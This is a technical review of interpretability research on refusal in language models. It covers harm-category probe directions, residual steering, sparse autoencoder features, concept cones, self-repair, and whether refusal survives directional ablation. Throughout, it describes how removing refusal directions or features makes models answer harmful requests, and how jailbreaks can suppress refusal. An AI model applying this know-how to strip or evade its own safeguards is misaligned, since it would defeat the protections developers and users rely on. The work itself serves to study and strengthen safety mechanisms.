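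In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, one for each of 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate. They trained each probe to separate ten harmful prompts from ten everyday Alpaca prompts. The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data.

Each probe has a weight vector, which is its estimate of the direction for that kind of harm. Shah and colleagues measured how many directions they needed to describe all 55 vectors. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of vectors, in decreasing order, the effective rank is the smallest m for which

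(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

The effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last, meaning that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length.

This result is weaker evidence against category signals than it seems. A probe that separates weapons requests from everyday instructions can work by detecting harm in general, so all 55 probes could have learned nearly the same thing. They may also have learned incidental differences between the two datasets, since their combined accuracy averaged only 65% on prompts from other sources.

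When Shah and colleagues grouped the vectors by similarity, the groups matched the benchmark's 11 broad categories no better than chance. Much of the remaining variation between the vectors could be noise, since each probe used only ten harmful prompts.

Joad and colleagues found less similar directions in Gemma 2 9B, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6 across their 11 groups of requests. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and another for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The four harm groups from SORRY-Bench (crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice) had much more similar directions, with cosines of 0.73 to 0.92.

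### How one direction can dominate distinct categories

A low effective rank and distinct category directions are compatible. Suppose n category vectors all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c. Each vector is then the sum of a part that all the categories share, with squared length c, and a part of its own, with squared length 1 − c. The single best direction accounts for this share of the total squared length:

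c + (1 − c)/n

| Vectors | Cosine | Share on one direction | Length of each vector's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.95 | 95% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 86% | 44% |
| 11 | 0.55 | 59% | 67% |

The first row gives the cosine that would produce the result for the 55 probes. The other rows use the average cosines in Gemma for the four SORRY-Bench groups and for all 11 groups.

Even in the first row, each category's own part is more than a fifth as long as its whole vector. A classifier can use a difference of that size if it is consistent from prompt to prompt. Effective rank measures how much of the vectors' length lies along a few directions, so it is a poor measure of how much information the rest contains.

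The two studies still disagree about how much the categories share. With 11 vectors and an average cosine of 0.55, reaching 95% would take ten directions instead of one. Part of the difference comes from the non-safety requests, because the average cosine rises to 0.81 when they are removed and only the SORRY-Bench groups are kept. The rest could come from the different models, prompts and methods.

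### Isolating a category's own part

Park and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To test whether the part of the refusal signal specific to a category affects behaviour, they isolated it and added it to the activations for harmless prompts.

The researchers first paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that matched them in topic and form. For example, they paired a request for a pornographic screenplay with one for a romantic drama, and a request for a plan to put all of one's savings into a single "meme stock" with one for an overview of diversification. They kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

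Park and colleagues used 100 pairs for each of 11 categories, 20 from each of five subcategories, and another 100 pairs spread about evenly across all the categories. For each set, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and computed a difference in means. This gave a harmfulness vector v for each category and a general harmfulness vector g from the mixed set.

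They then subtracted the part of each category's vector that lay along the general one. With ĝ as g scaled to length 1, the category residual is

u = v − (v·ĝ)ĝ

This is the ablation formula applied to a vector instead of an activation. For example, if g = (0, 5) and v = (2, 4), then ĝ = (0, 1) and v·ĝ = 4, so u = (2, 4) − (0, 4) = (2, 0). The residual u has no component along general harmfulness at that layer.

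For steering, Park and colleagues scaled the residual to length 1, giving û, and added it at every layer:

x' = x + α|g|û

They set α to 0.25 in Gemma and Llama. That value had little effect in Qwen, so they used 0.6 there. Effect sizes therefore can't be compared between Qwen and the other models.

They ran two tests on the same 100 Alpaca prompts, leaving out any that the unsteered model refused. In one, they asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm and counted how often steering changed its answer to "Certainly". In the other, they gave the model the instruction itself and counted how often steering made it refuse, detecting refusals with a list of ten phrases. A second set of 100 prompts gave consistent results.

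### What the residuals did

The effect on judged harm varied greatly between categories but followed much the same order in all three models:

| Increase in judged harm | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or near zero | Malware; economic harm; fraud; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

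Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Park and colleagues calculated it for each pair of models:

| Models | Judged harm | Induced refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Gemma and Llama ranked the 11 categories almost identically for judged harm. Their correlation of 0.97 is what you would get by swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking. The rankings for induced refusal agreed less. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. The correlation of 0.59 between Llama and Qwen is also just below the usual 5% significance threshold, which is about 0.62 for 11 items.

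Within each model, residuals that raised judged harm more also tended to cause more refusals, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. In Qwen, however, the hate residual raised the share of prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0% of prompts, while the illegal-activity residual raised judged harm by just 5.1 points but caused refusals on 7.1%. These refusal rates correspond to about one prompt and seven prompts, so the difference between them could be chance. The gap between the hate residual's effects on judged harm and on refusal is too large to be chance, and it means that Qwen can judge a request harmful without refusing it.

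The category pattern may partly reflect how Park and colleagues built the general vector. Five of the 11 categories (illegal activity, malware, economic harm, fraud and privacy violation) have a lot in common. A general vector computed from this mix would already capture much of what makes requests in these five harmful, leaving little in their residuals. Hate and adult content are less like the other categories, so more of their harmfulness would remain. A set of mostly hateful and sexual prompts might produce a different pattern.

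Sampling error could also leave some general harmfulness in every residual. Suppose the estimated general vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the true one. A category with no signal of its own would still get a small residual, whose cosine with true general harmfulness would be 0.2. Scaling that residual to length 1 would enlarge the error. This error could make harmless prompts seem harmful, just as a real category signal could.

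### Inducing refusal and sustaining it

A residual that clearly causes refusal when added may still do nothing to preserve refusals after ablation. For example, when Joad and colleagues added Gemma's hate-speech direction at high strength, the model refused all 200 of their test prompts, half of which were harmless. When they ablated the direction, only 0.4% of the model's refusals disappeared.

Adding a residual may also strengthen the shared refusal signal that ablation removes. Park and colleagues made the residuals perpendicular to general harmfulness, which is not the same as the refusal direction, so a residual could still have a component along the refusal direction. The prompt pairs make this more likely. The model refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one, so the resulting vectors may reflect the difference between refusing and answering as well as the difference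 in harm.

Later layers can also convert a residual into a general harmfulness signal. In a third experiment, Park and colleagues added each residual at one layer and measured how closely the activations at later layers aligned with the general harmfulness vector. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random directions did, usually most strongly when added in the middle or later layers. If a residual causes refusal by strengthening this shared signal, ablating the signal could stop those refusals too.

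Scaling adds another uncertainty, because Park and colleagues gave every residual in a model the same length at each layer, whatever its original length. In the two-dimensional example, the residual's natural length is 2, but an α of 0.6 would add a vector of length 3. A residual that is very short in real requests could have a large effect when scaled up, even though it contributes little to the model's normal refusals.

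Joad and colleagues ran ablation tests on two of these models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, which allows a rough comparison. In both models, the residual for hate, harassment and violence had one of the two largest effects on judged harm. Yet in the ablation tests, both refused almost no hate-speech prompts once a general safety direction was removed. The studies used different prompts, and the residual's category is broader than hate speech, but a strong category residual evidently does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing.

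Adult content is a better candidate for having its own refusal signal. Its residual had a strong effect, and Kimi K2 kept refusing explicit content after its cybersecurity edit. But these results come from different models, and no one has shown that such a residual caused Kimi K2's refusals.

Among the studies covered here, only Shah and colleagues tested removing directions for many narrow harm categories at once. They removed all 55 probe directions from the attention outputs at five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of safe responses to JailbreakBench requests went from 89% to 91%. The directions were good for detecting harmful requests but were not necessary for safe responses in this test. Refusal could still have relied on harm information elsewhere, because the edit left other layers and the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

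### Separate features for two kinds of refusal

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* provides the best evidence that a model can lose one kind of refusal and keep another. In its experiment on Gemma 2 9B, removing features linked to harmful requests cut harm refusals from 100% to 55% but left refusals of self-reference prompts, such as requests for the system prompt, at 100%. Removing features linked to self-reference cut self-reference refusals to 35% but harm refusals only to 95%.

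This is a double dissociation, meaning that each removal mostly affects its own kind of refusal. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. If only the harm refusals had fallen, they might have been easier to disrupt. But the self-reference refusals fell after the other removal, so one kind being easier to disrupt cannot explain both results.

These rates came from word matching and exaggerate how much the model's behaviour changed. After harm-related features were removed, a language-model judge still classed 70% of responses to harmful requests as refusals and 5% as deflections. The other 25% were neither, compared with the 45% suggested by word matching.

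The change for self-reference prompts was smaller still, because most of the lost refusals became deflections. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose by 0.20 for these prompts (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55) and by 0.85 for harmful requests (0.30 to 1.50). Harmful requests are therefore the only category with good evidence that the researchers selectively changed what the model would disclose.

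The effects also depended on the layer. The figures above come from layer 20 of 42. At layer 31, removing harm-related features raised compliance by 0.75 points on harmful requests and 0.65 on self-reference prompts, so the effect was no longer selective. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* interprets the different patterns across layers as evidence for two separate mechanisms. But separate detectors that feed a shared later stage could produce the same spillover. Ablating that shared stage would then affect both kinds of refusal.

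The experiment compares harmful requests with requests about the model itself, so it does not compare two harm categories. The directions for these two kinds of request had a cosine of only 0.25, compared with 0.73 to 0.92 between the SORRY-Bench groups, so refusals of fraud and hate speech would probably be harder to separate. The harmful set had only 20 test prompts on mixed subjects such as drugs and weapons, so it could not show differences between harm categories either.

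Another test in the same study suggests the harm direction affects the wording of refusals. The researchers added this direction while Gemma answered ten self-reference prompts. The frequency of words and phrases associated with harm refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions. The model still refused more than 80% of the prompts. When asked for its safety guidelines, for example, it no longer introduced itself as an AI assistant and instead declined to help with illegal or harmful activities.

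The word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which accounted for part of the increase. The opposite intervention, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests, changed the wording much less. A smaller Gemma model also showed the stronger effect, but over a narrower range of steering strengths.

### A shared core of refusal features

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, and found that different kinds of refusal rely on many of the same features. They examined the token just before the model's response. For each feature and each of their 11 groups, they calculated

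Δ = share of refused prompts on which the feature is active − share of answered prompts on which it is active

A feature with a high Δ is active mainly when the model is about to refuse. The comparison used the top 1,000 features by Δ for each group, out of 16,384 in the autoencoder.

The lists overlapped heavily. Joad and colleagues report that 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. These totals can't be right, because their own tables show some pairs of lists sharing only 731 to 787 features, and any feature in all 11 lists must be shared by every pair. Even 731 is far more than the roughly 61 features that two random lists of this length would share.

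The overlap may still be inflated. A Gemma autoencoder of this size has only about 91 features active at a typical token, according to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. If many of these tie at zero, the same features could fill every list. Most groups also used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, which would increase the overlap further.

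Steering with far fewer features gives better evidence for a shared core. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the top ten features for each group and added the result to the activations. In Gemma, this raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 50% to between 71% and 100%, depending on the group. Random features had much weaker effects. Ten features were enough to induce refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on them.

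Other features were specific to one group. Some responded to requests for harassment or threats, some to requests for help with crimes, and some to requests for images or translations of audio. Joad and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each feature from the prompts that activated it most, and the label sometimes changed with the set of prompts. GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests with missing input in the combined data, malware and doxxing requests in the crime group, and translation of attached media in the unsupported group. A shared feature may therefore represent something broader than any one of its labels, or several unrelated things.

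### How a model refuses and whether it refuses

Joad and colleagues conclude from these results that the different directions mainly change how a model refuses, not whether it does. At high strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse most harmless prompts, but the reasons it gave varied more. With the humanizing direction, every refusal the judge examined cited the model's limitations, while the direction from incomplete requests mostly led it to say it didn't understand.

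This distinction mainly separates safety refusals from other kinds. With the directions for crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice, most refusals in all three models gave safety or ethical reasons. The judge sorted responses into broad types, so it could have missed finer differences. In one example, the unqualified-advice direction led Gemma to add that it was not a lawyer when it refused to help with a theft. The distinction was also less clear in Llama and Qwen, where the humanizing direction most often produced safety refusals.

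The directions were not equally effective at lower strengths. At less than a third of the maximum strength, Gemma refused 38% of harmless prompts with the humanizing direction and 82% with the unqualified-advice direction. The directions may have similar effects at high strength largely because refusal rates cannot exceed 100%.

The conclusion is also based on adding directions. Ablating the same directions had effects ranging from almost no change to the loss of most refusals in Qwen. A shared core explains why many directions can induce refusal, but not why removing some of them reduces refusal much more than removing others.

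A model could easily have both shared refusal features and category-specific detection. Joad and colleagues examined the token just before the response, where the model may already have combined several kinds of information into a common signal to refuse. Park and colleagues took their vectors from an earlier point, the user's last token. The model could therefore represent a category separately while reading the request and still depend on the shared features to refuse. Ablating those features would then remove the refusal, even though a probe could still identify the category.

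### Categories that overlap

All of these experiments rely on the categories being meaningful units. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post about refusal experiments, reports that harm categories are "very entangled and poorly defined". It gives the example of a question about the proportions for mixing two chemicals, which may be dangerous in a garage and harmless in a laboratory. The same words can therefore belong to different categories depending on who is asking and why.

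The post also warns that geometrically distinct directions do not prove distinct causes. It appears to describe the same Gemma experiments as *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, so it isn't independent evidence for separate refusal signals. The paper describes the self-reference direction as mainly detecting the category, but the post describes one of its two directions as mostly related to vocabulary and much weaker at detecting the category. If these are the same direction, the two accounts disagree and its role is still unclear.

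The categories also overlap in the benchmarks. In the test set for the ten-category classifier, the 982 prompts had 1,505 category labels, or about 1.5 each. In the taxonomy that Park and colleagues used, cybercrime falls under illegal activity but malware is a separate category, and weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm. Moving these subcategories would change the category vectors and therefore the residuals.

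A surviving refusal is harder to attribute to one category when categories overlap. Suppose an ablated model still refuses 20 of 50 prompts labelled as harassment, and all 20 also contain sexual content. The surviving signal could be for sexual content rather than harassment. An auditor can check this by comparing refusal rates on harassment prompts with and without sexual content, and on sexual prompts with and without harassment.

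### Testing for an independent signal

A direct test would remove any component of a category's residual that lies along the ablated direction, then add the rest to the ablated model while it answers harmless prompts. If refusals increase, the residual can cause refusal without the ablated direction. If adding it increases refusals only in the original model, the residual probably works through the shared signal.

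The comparison needs random directions of the same length and residuals from other categories as controls. Without them, the researcher could mistake a general disturbance of the model, or a refusal signal shared by several categories, for a signal specific to one category. The strength of the intervention should also match the residual's usual size in real requests from the category, so that a positive result is evidence about the model's normal behaviour.

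A positive result would show that the residual can cause refusal after ablation, but not that it causes the refusals that remain. To test that, the researcher could check whether the category's prompts that the ablated model still refuses have larger components along the residual than those it now answers, even among requests of similar severity. None of the experiments described here combined these tests, so it remains unknown whether any harm category has its own refusal signal that survives ablation.

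## Can other signals replace the one removed?

A model may keep refusing after ablation because another signal can also produce the refusal. This backup signal responds to harmful requests in general, unlike a category's own signal, which responds to one kind of request, such as hate speech. If the backup were equally strong for every category, ablation would leave about the same share of refusals in each. The backup must therefore be stronger for violence than for fraud to explain why a model keeps refusing requests about violence but not about fraud.

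### When two signals are redundant

Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals, A and B, add up to more than 3.

| Request | A | B | Both present | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 2 | 4, refuses | 2, answers | 2, answers |
| Severe | 4 | 4 | 8, refuses | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |

The model refuses the mild request only when both signals are present, but either one is enough for it to refuse the severe request. The same two signals can therefore be redundant in one category but not in another.

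If removing signal A stops a refusal, signal B was not a backup for that refusal, even if removing B alone would also have stopped it. The evidence for a backup is that the model still refuses when either signal is removed alone but stops refusing when both are removed.

### Several directions that control refusal

The difference in means gives one refusal direction, but a model may have others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

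They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone has n basis vectors b₁, …, bₙ, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. It contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because a negative weight would work against refusal.

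Wollschläger and colleagues checked each cone by ablating 256 directions drawn at random from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although the least effective directions became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams are wider.

A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose the model has only one refusal signal, along (0.71, 0.71), and a request's activation is (7.1, 7.1). Ablating b₁ leaves (0, 7.1), which reduces the component along the signal from 10 to 5. Ablating b₂ reduces it by the same amount. If half the signal is too little to cause refusal, ablating either direction will stop the refusal, so b₁ and b₂ will look like two separate mechanisms.

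### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

If v and r both have length 1 and are at right angles, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

r·(x − (x·v)v) = x·r − (x·v)(r·v) = x·r

Ablating v leaves the component along an orthogonal direction r unchanged only at the point of ablation, because later layers can use the component along v to compute the component along r. Suppose x = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), and the next layer adds half of the component along v to the component along r. In the original model, the component along r grows from 4 to 5.5. After v is ablated, the component along v is 0, so the next layer adds nothing and the component along r stays at 4.

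Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect with a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Most of Park and colleagues' category residuals interacted similarly with general harmfulness.

The paper therefore proposes a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

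cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

Here x₋μ is the activation at that layer after ablating μ there and at all earlier layers. Removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network. Real activations meet this condition only approximately, and the researchers checked it only at the last token of the prompt, so two directions that pass could still interact at other token positions.

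Several directions nearly met the condition, both with the difference in means and with one another. Ablating any one of them stopped refusals much more often than ablating a random vector, though each further direction had a smaller effect. Removing several directions has suppressed more refusal than removing one.

This is good evidence that refusal in these models has more than one component, but weaker evidence of backups. When ablating a single direction stopped a refusal, the other directions did not preserve it, so backups could explain only the refusals that survived each single ablation. In Gemma 2 2B, different directions from the cone seemed to work on partly different prompts, which would be necessary for backups to produce a category pattern. But the results are not split by category, so they don't show whether those prompts shared a subject.

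### Smaller directions that feed a dominant one

A model can also have many safety-related directions, none of which acts as a backup. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, then compared its activations before and after. The training lowered the average StrongREJECT score for jailbreaks, where lower is safer, from 0.65 to 0.05.

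The researchers approximated the change in activations with a linear map,

x(after) ≈ Wx(before) + b

and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which training had changed the activations most. The largest, which they call the dominant direction, predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as fictional scenarios or instructions to play a role.

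Pan and colleagues then removed directions while the model was responding. Removing the dominant direction left the model unable to refuse at all, while removing one of the smaller directions left it unable to refuse only one family of jailbreaks.

The smaller directions therefore seem to affect refusal mainly by strengthening or weakening the dominant one. They can't replace it, and an auditor who found them with a probe could easily overestimate how many independent safeguards the model had. The analysis detects only what the extra training changed, so it would miss a backup from earlier training. If such a backup were strong, however, some refusals should have survived the removal of the dominant direction.

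The experiment compared types of jailbreak rather than harm categories, and it tested one specially trained model. Another model could have a smaller direction that triggers refusal through a separate path.

### Self-repair and dormant features

The backups considered so far are always active, whereas in self-repair, later layers compensate only after a researcher removes something. In the earlier example with x = (3, 4), suppose that when the component along v is below 3, the next layer adds the difference to the component along r. In the original model, the component along v is 3, so the layer adds nothing and the component along r stays at 4. After ablation of v, the layer adds 3 and the component along r rises to 7. Ablating v at every layer would prevent the model from rebuilding the component along v, but not from strengthening the one along r.

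Researchers also call this the hydra effect, a name from a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of it in the refusals of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, the team looked for a set of sparse autoencoder features whose removal would make the model give a harmful answer. They found such a set for 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced five harmful answers in Gemma and none in Llama.

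Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts in question. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so these features should not have mattered. But when the researchers removed only the active ones, the number of harmful answers dropped:

| Model | Harmful answers, whole set removed | Harmful answers, only active features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | about 284 | 103 |
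| Llama 3.1 8B | about 603 | 372 |

The most likely explanation is that removing the active features switches on some of the dormant ones, which then help to block a harmful answer. A direct check supports this, since 74% of the redundant features in Llama became active after the researchers removed the active ones.

It is less clear that these features are a backup for refusal. Prakash and colleagues counted harmful answers with the HarmBench classifier, so some of the drop in harmful answers may reflect incoherent or harmless text instead of refusals. Raising the dormant features during harmless requests gave mixed results. Gemma began to describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher values, refused to discuss it. Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no".

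The position of the features is also a problem for any explanation by category. In Llama, about 97% of the features that switched on did so at the marker that opens the text. These models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the opening marker contains no information about the request. A feature there could make the model more cautious in general, but it could not distinguish a request about violence from one about fraud. Gemma's redundant features were spread over more tokens, so this objection is weaker there.

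Prakash and colleagues also sorted Llama's refusal-related features by the kinds of harmful prompt that activated them. Most responded to "dangerous or sensitive topics", often together with other kinds of harm. Three people then labelled a sample of the features, using each feature's description and the text that activated it most strongly, and their labels matched the original ones only 13.42% of the time. The labels are too unreliable to show whether any backup signal favours one category.

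There are also fewer separate signals than features. The researchers found another group of features in Llama whose activity interacted statistically with the original features'. Removing this group switched off 12% of the active original features and cut the activity of the others by 81%. Doing the same in Gemma switched off only 3% and did not weaken the rest. Llama's features evidently depend heavily on one another, so few of them could serve as independent backups.

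### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The model's representation of harm is an obvious candidate for a signal that could replace the removed refusal direction. Most experiments can't distinguish this representation from refusal, because the harmful prompts they use are also the ones the model refuses. For example, the refusal features that Joad and colleagues found could represent either harm or refusal.

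In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these prompts resembled those for other prompts of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those for other prompts that received the same response, an answer or a refusal. The model thus seems to represent harmfulness at the earlier position and whether it will refuse at the later one.

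The difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the earlier position gives the harmfulness direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Removing the refusal direction would therefore preserve about 99.5% of the harmfulness direction's length, according to the formula for what ablation leaves.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the two represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply-inversion test, which Park and colleagues later used on their category residuals. The researchers ask the model whether a request could cause harm, and tell it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is then an agreeable word for a harmful request and a word that resembles a refusal for a harmless one. The table shows the typical answers.

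| Request | No intervention | Change along the harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The model was asked to assess requests, with "Certainly" meaning that a request was harmful and "No" meaning that it was safe. Changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment. Adding the refusal direction led it to answer "No" even for harmful requests. If the refusal direction had made requests seem more harmful, the model would have answered "Certainly". The direction seems instead to promote words associated with refusal, although "No" is a proper answer to this question, not a refusal to answer it.

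Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test on two other models. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a further test on Llama, which used random directions of the same size as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed none of the replies. The evidence for the separation is therefore stronger in some models than in others.

The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on where researchers measure them. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later point. The cosine was 0.977 when both directions came from the instruction token and from overlapping sets of prompts.

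If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a model can lose one and keep the other. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal without changing the model's assessment of harm. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on that assessment. Harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two signals as separable, and trains models to link them more closely.

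After its refusal direction is ablated, a model may therefore still represent that a request is harmful and what kind of harm it involves. This information alone is usually not enough to cause refusal, since ablation removed nearly all refusals in many of the models Arditi and colleagues tested. It could keep a category refused only if the model had some path from harmfulness to refusal that did not use the ablated direction.

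### What information the model uses to refuse

A refusal that depends on several kinds of information might be harder to remove than one that depends on a single cue. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, to find out which information matters. One pair contrasts embezzling an employer's money with managing it honestly.

An interchange test runs the model on one request, replaces part of its internal activity with the activity from the twin, and measures how far the refusal signal moves. Restricting the replacement to a chosen set of directions shows how much those directions contribute:

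transfer = effect of replacing only the chosen directions / effect of the full replacement

A transfer of 0 means that the chosen directions have no influence, and a transfer of 1 means that they reproduce the whole effect.

Reblitz-Richardson took the directions from a contrast between morally loaded and neutral text, and gradually increased their number. The experiment also measured a second signal, which tracks whether the model judges something to be right or wrong. The results for OLMo-3-7B combine 42 pairs for refusal:

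| Moral directions replaced | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Moral content beyond three directions continued to affect judgment but not refusal. The harmfulness direction alone had a transfer to refusal of 0.33, slightly more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal and only slightly on the model's wider moral knowledge.

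The conclusion about moral knowledge is better supported than the one about harm. A transfer of 0.33 leaves two thirds of the effect unexplained, and that part could include signals for particular categories. The gap between refusal and judgment is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for one measure of it (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero.

Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Reblitz-Richardson compared it with OLMo at layer 12, before the point where Llama appears to settle on refusing.

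| Model, at layer 12 | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In Llama, moral content influenced refusal about as much as it influenced judgment, and about twice as much as it influenced refusal in OLMo. The harmfulness direction alone had a transfer of 0.59, so Llama seems to use broader moral content as well as harm. OLMo's refusal and judgment figures are fairly close at this layer, so the models differ less sharply than they appear to in the larger OLMo table.

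Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two. Its transfer to refusal was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the harmfulness direction alone, but 19 pairs were too few to classify it.

### Does this explain Llama's remaining refusals?

Llama kept about half of its refusals after Reblitz-Richardson's edit, while OLMo and Qwen kept none. Perhaps the edit removed one of several kinds of information that lead Llama to refuse, and the others still caused many refusals.

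Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, whereas random edits of the same size left it at about 75%. OLMo's accuracy rose slightly after its refusal direction was removed, from 75% to 79%. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem more closely connected in Llama than in OLMo.

But all of that information could feed into a single direction, as it appears to in Pan and colleagues' model, and removing that direction would stop every refusal. Qwen may also be a counterexample, since none of its refusals remained even though they probably depend on more than the harmfulness direction.

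A simpler explanation is timing. Reblitz-Richardson found that swapping out harmful content reduced Llama's refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, so refusal seems to be determined early. An edit to one layer may come too late to undo what earlier layers have written. The remaining refusals would then result from partial removal, not from a backup signal. Arditi and colleagues' success with fuller ablation in the closely related Llama 3 8B also favours this explanation.

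The comparison can't settle the question because only one model shows each pattern. Llama and OLMo have different developers, tokenizers and training, and any of these differences could affect how well refusals survive. Reblitz-Richardson suggests varying one property at a time, for example by training different versions of the same base model.

Breaking down Llama's remaining refusals by category would also help distinguish between two explanations. If broader moral content sustains the refusals, they should be more common in requests that involve cruelty or betrayal than in technical requests where the only moral cue is possible harm. If partial removal is responsible, they should be concentrated in the categories that originally had the largest component along the refusal direction.

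### Evidence for a backup in one category

To attribute a category's surviving refusals to a backup signal, a researcher would need to identify the signal and measure how much it contributes to refusal with and without the refusal direction. The table gives invented results for two categories.

| Category | Both signals present | Refusal direction removed | Backup removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
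| Violence | 100% | 60% | 98% | 5% |
| Fraud | 100% | 8% | 97% | 4% |

After ablation, the model still refuses 60% of requests about violence and 8% of those about fraud. Removing the backup as well lowers these rates to 5% and 4%. In the original model, removing only the backup makes almost no difference to either category. A backup that is stronger for violence would produce this pattern. The existence of a backup alone would not explain the difference between the categories.

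A signal that responds only to violence could produce the same numbers as a general backup signal. The researcher could distinguish them by measuring the signal on fraud requests, where a general backup would be present but weaker and a violence-only signal would be absent.

The experiment would also need the usual checks for partial removal and differences in severity, controls with random directions or features, and test prompts that the researcher did not use to find the backup signal. The model should still answer coherently when both signals are removed.

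To show self-repair, the researcher would also have to find that the backup becomes more active after ablation, and that the increase is larger for violence than for fraud. Refusal rates cannot show this because a backup that was active all along would produce the same rates. If a model already refuses every request before ablation, an active backup cannot make it refuse more.

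## What pretraining and safety training contribute

A model may keep refusing one category after ablation because training treated that category differently. For example, the training data may have contained more refusals of that kind, or longer ones. None of the studies discussed here tested this explanation separately for each category, but they show that training can greatly change the overall refusal rate after ablation. In one model, a change in fine-tuning raised that rate from 15% to 91%.

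### Safety data in pretraining

Developers usually teach refusal after pretraining, but Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, began during pretraining, with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and changed the pretraining data in steps. First they kept only text scored 0. Next they added text scored 1 to 3, rewritten to explain the risks. They then turned text scored 4 and 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses and gives reasons, and later into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they marked harmful text by inserting a special tag at random points.

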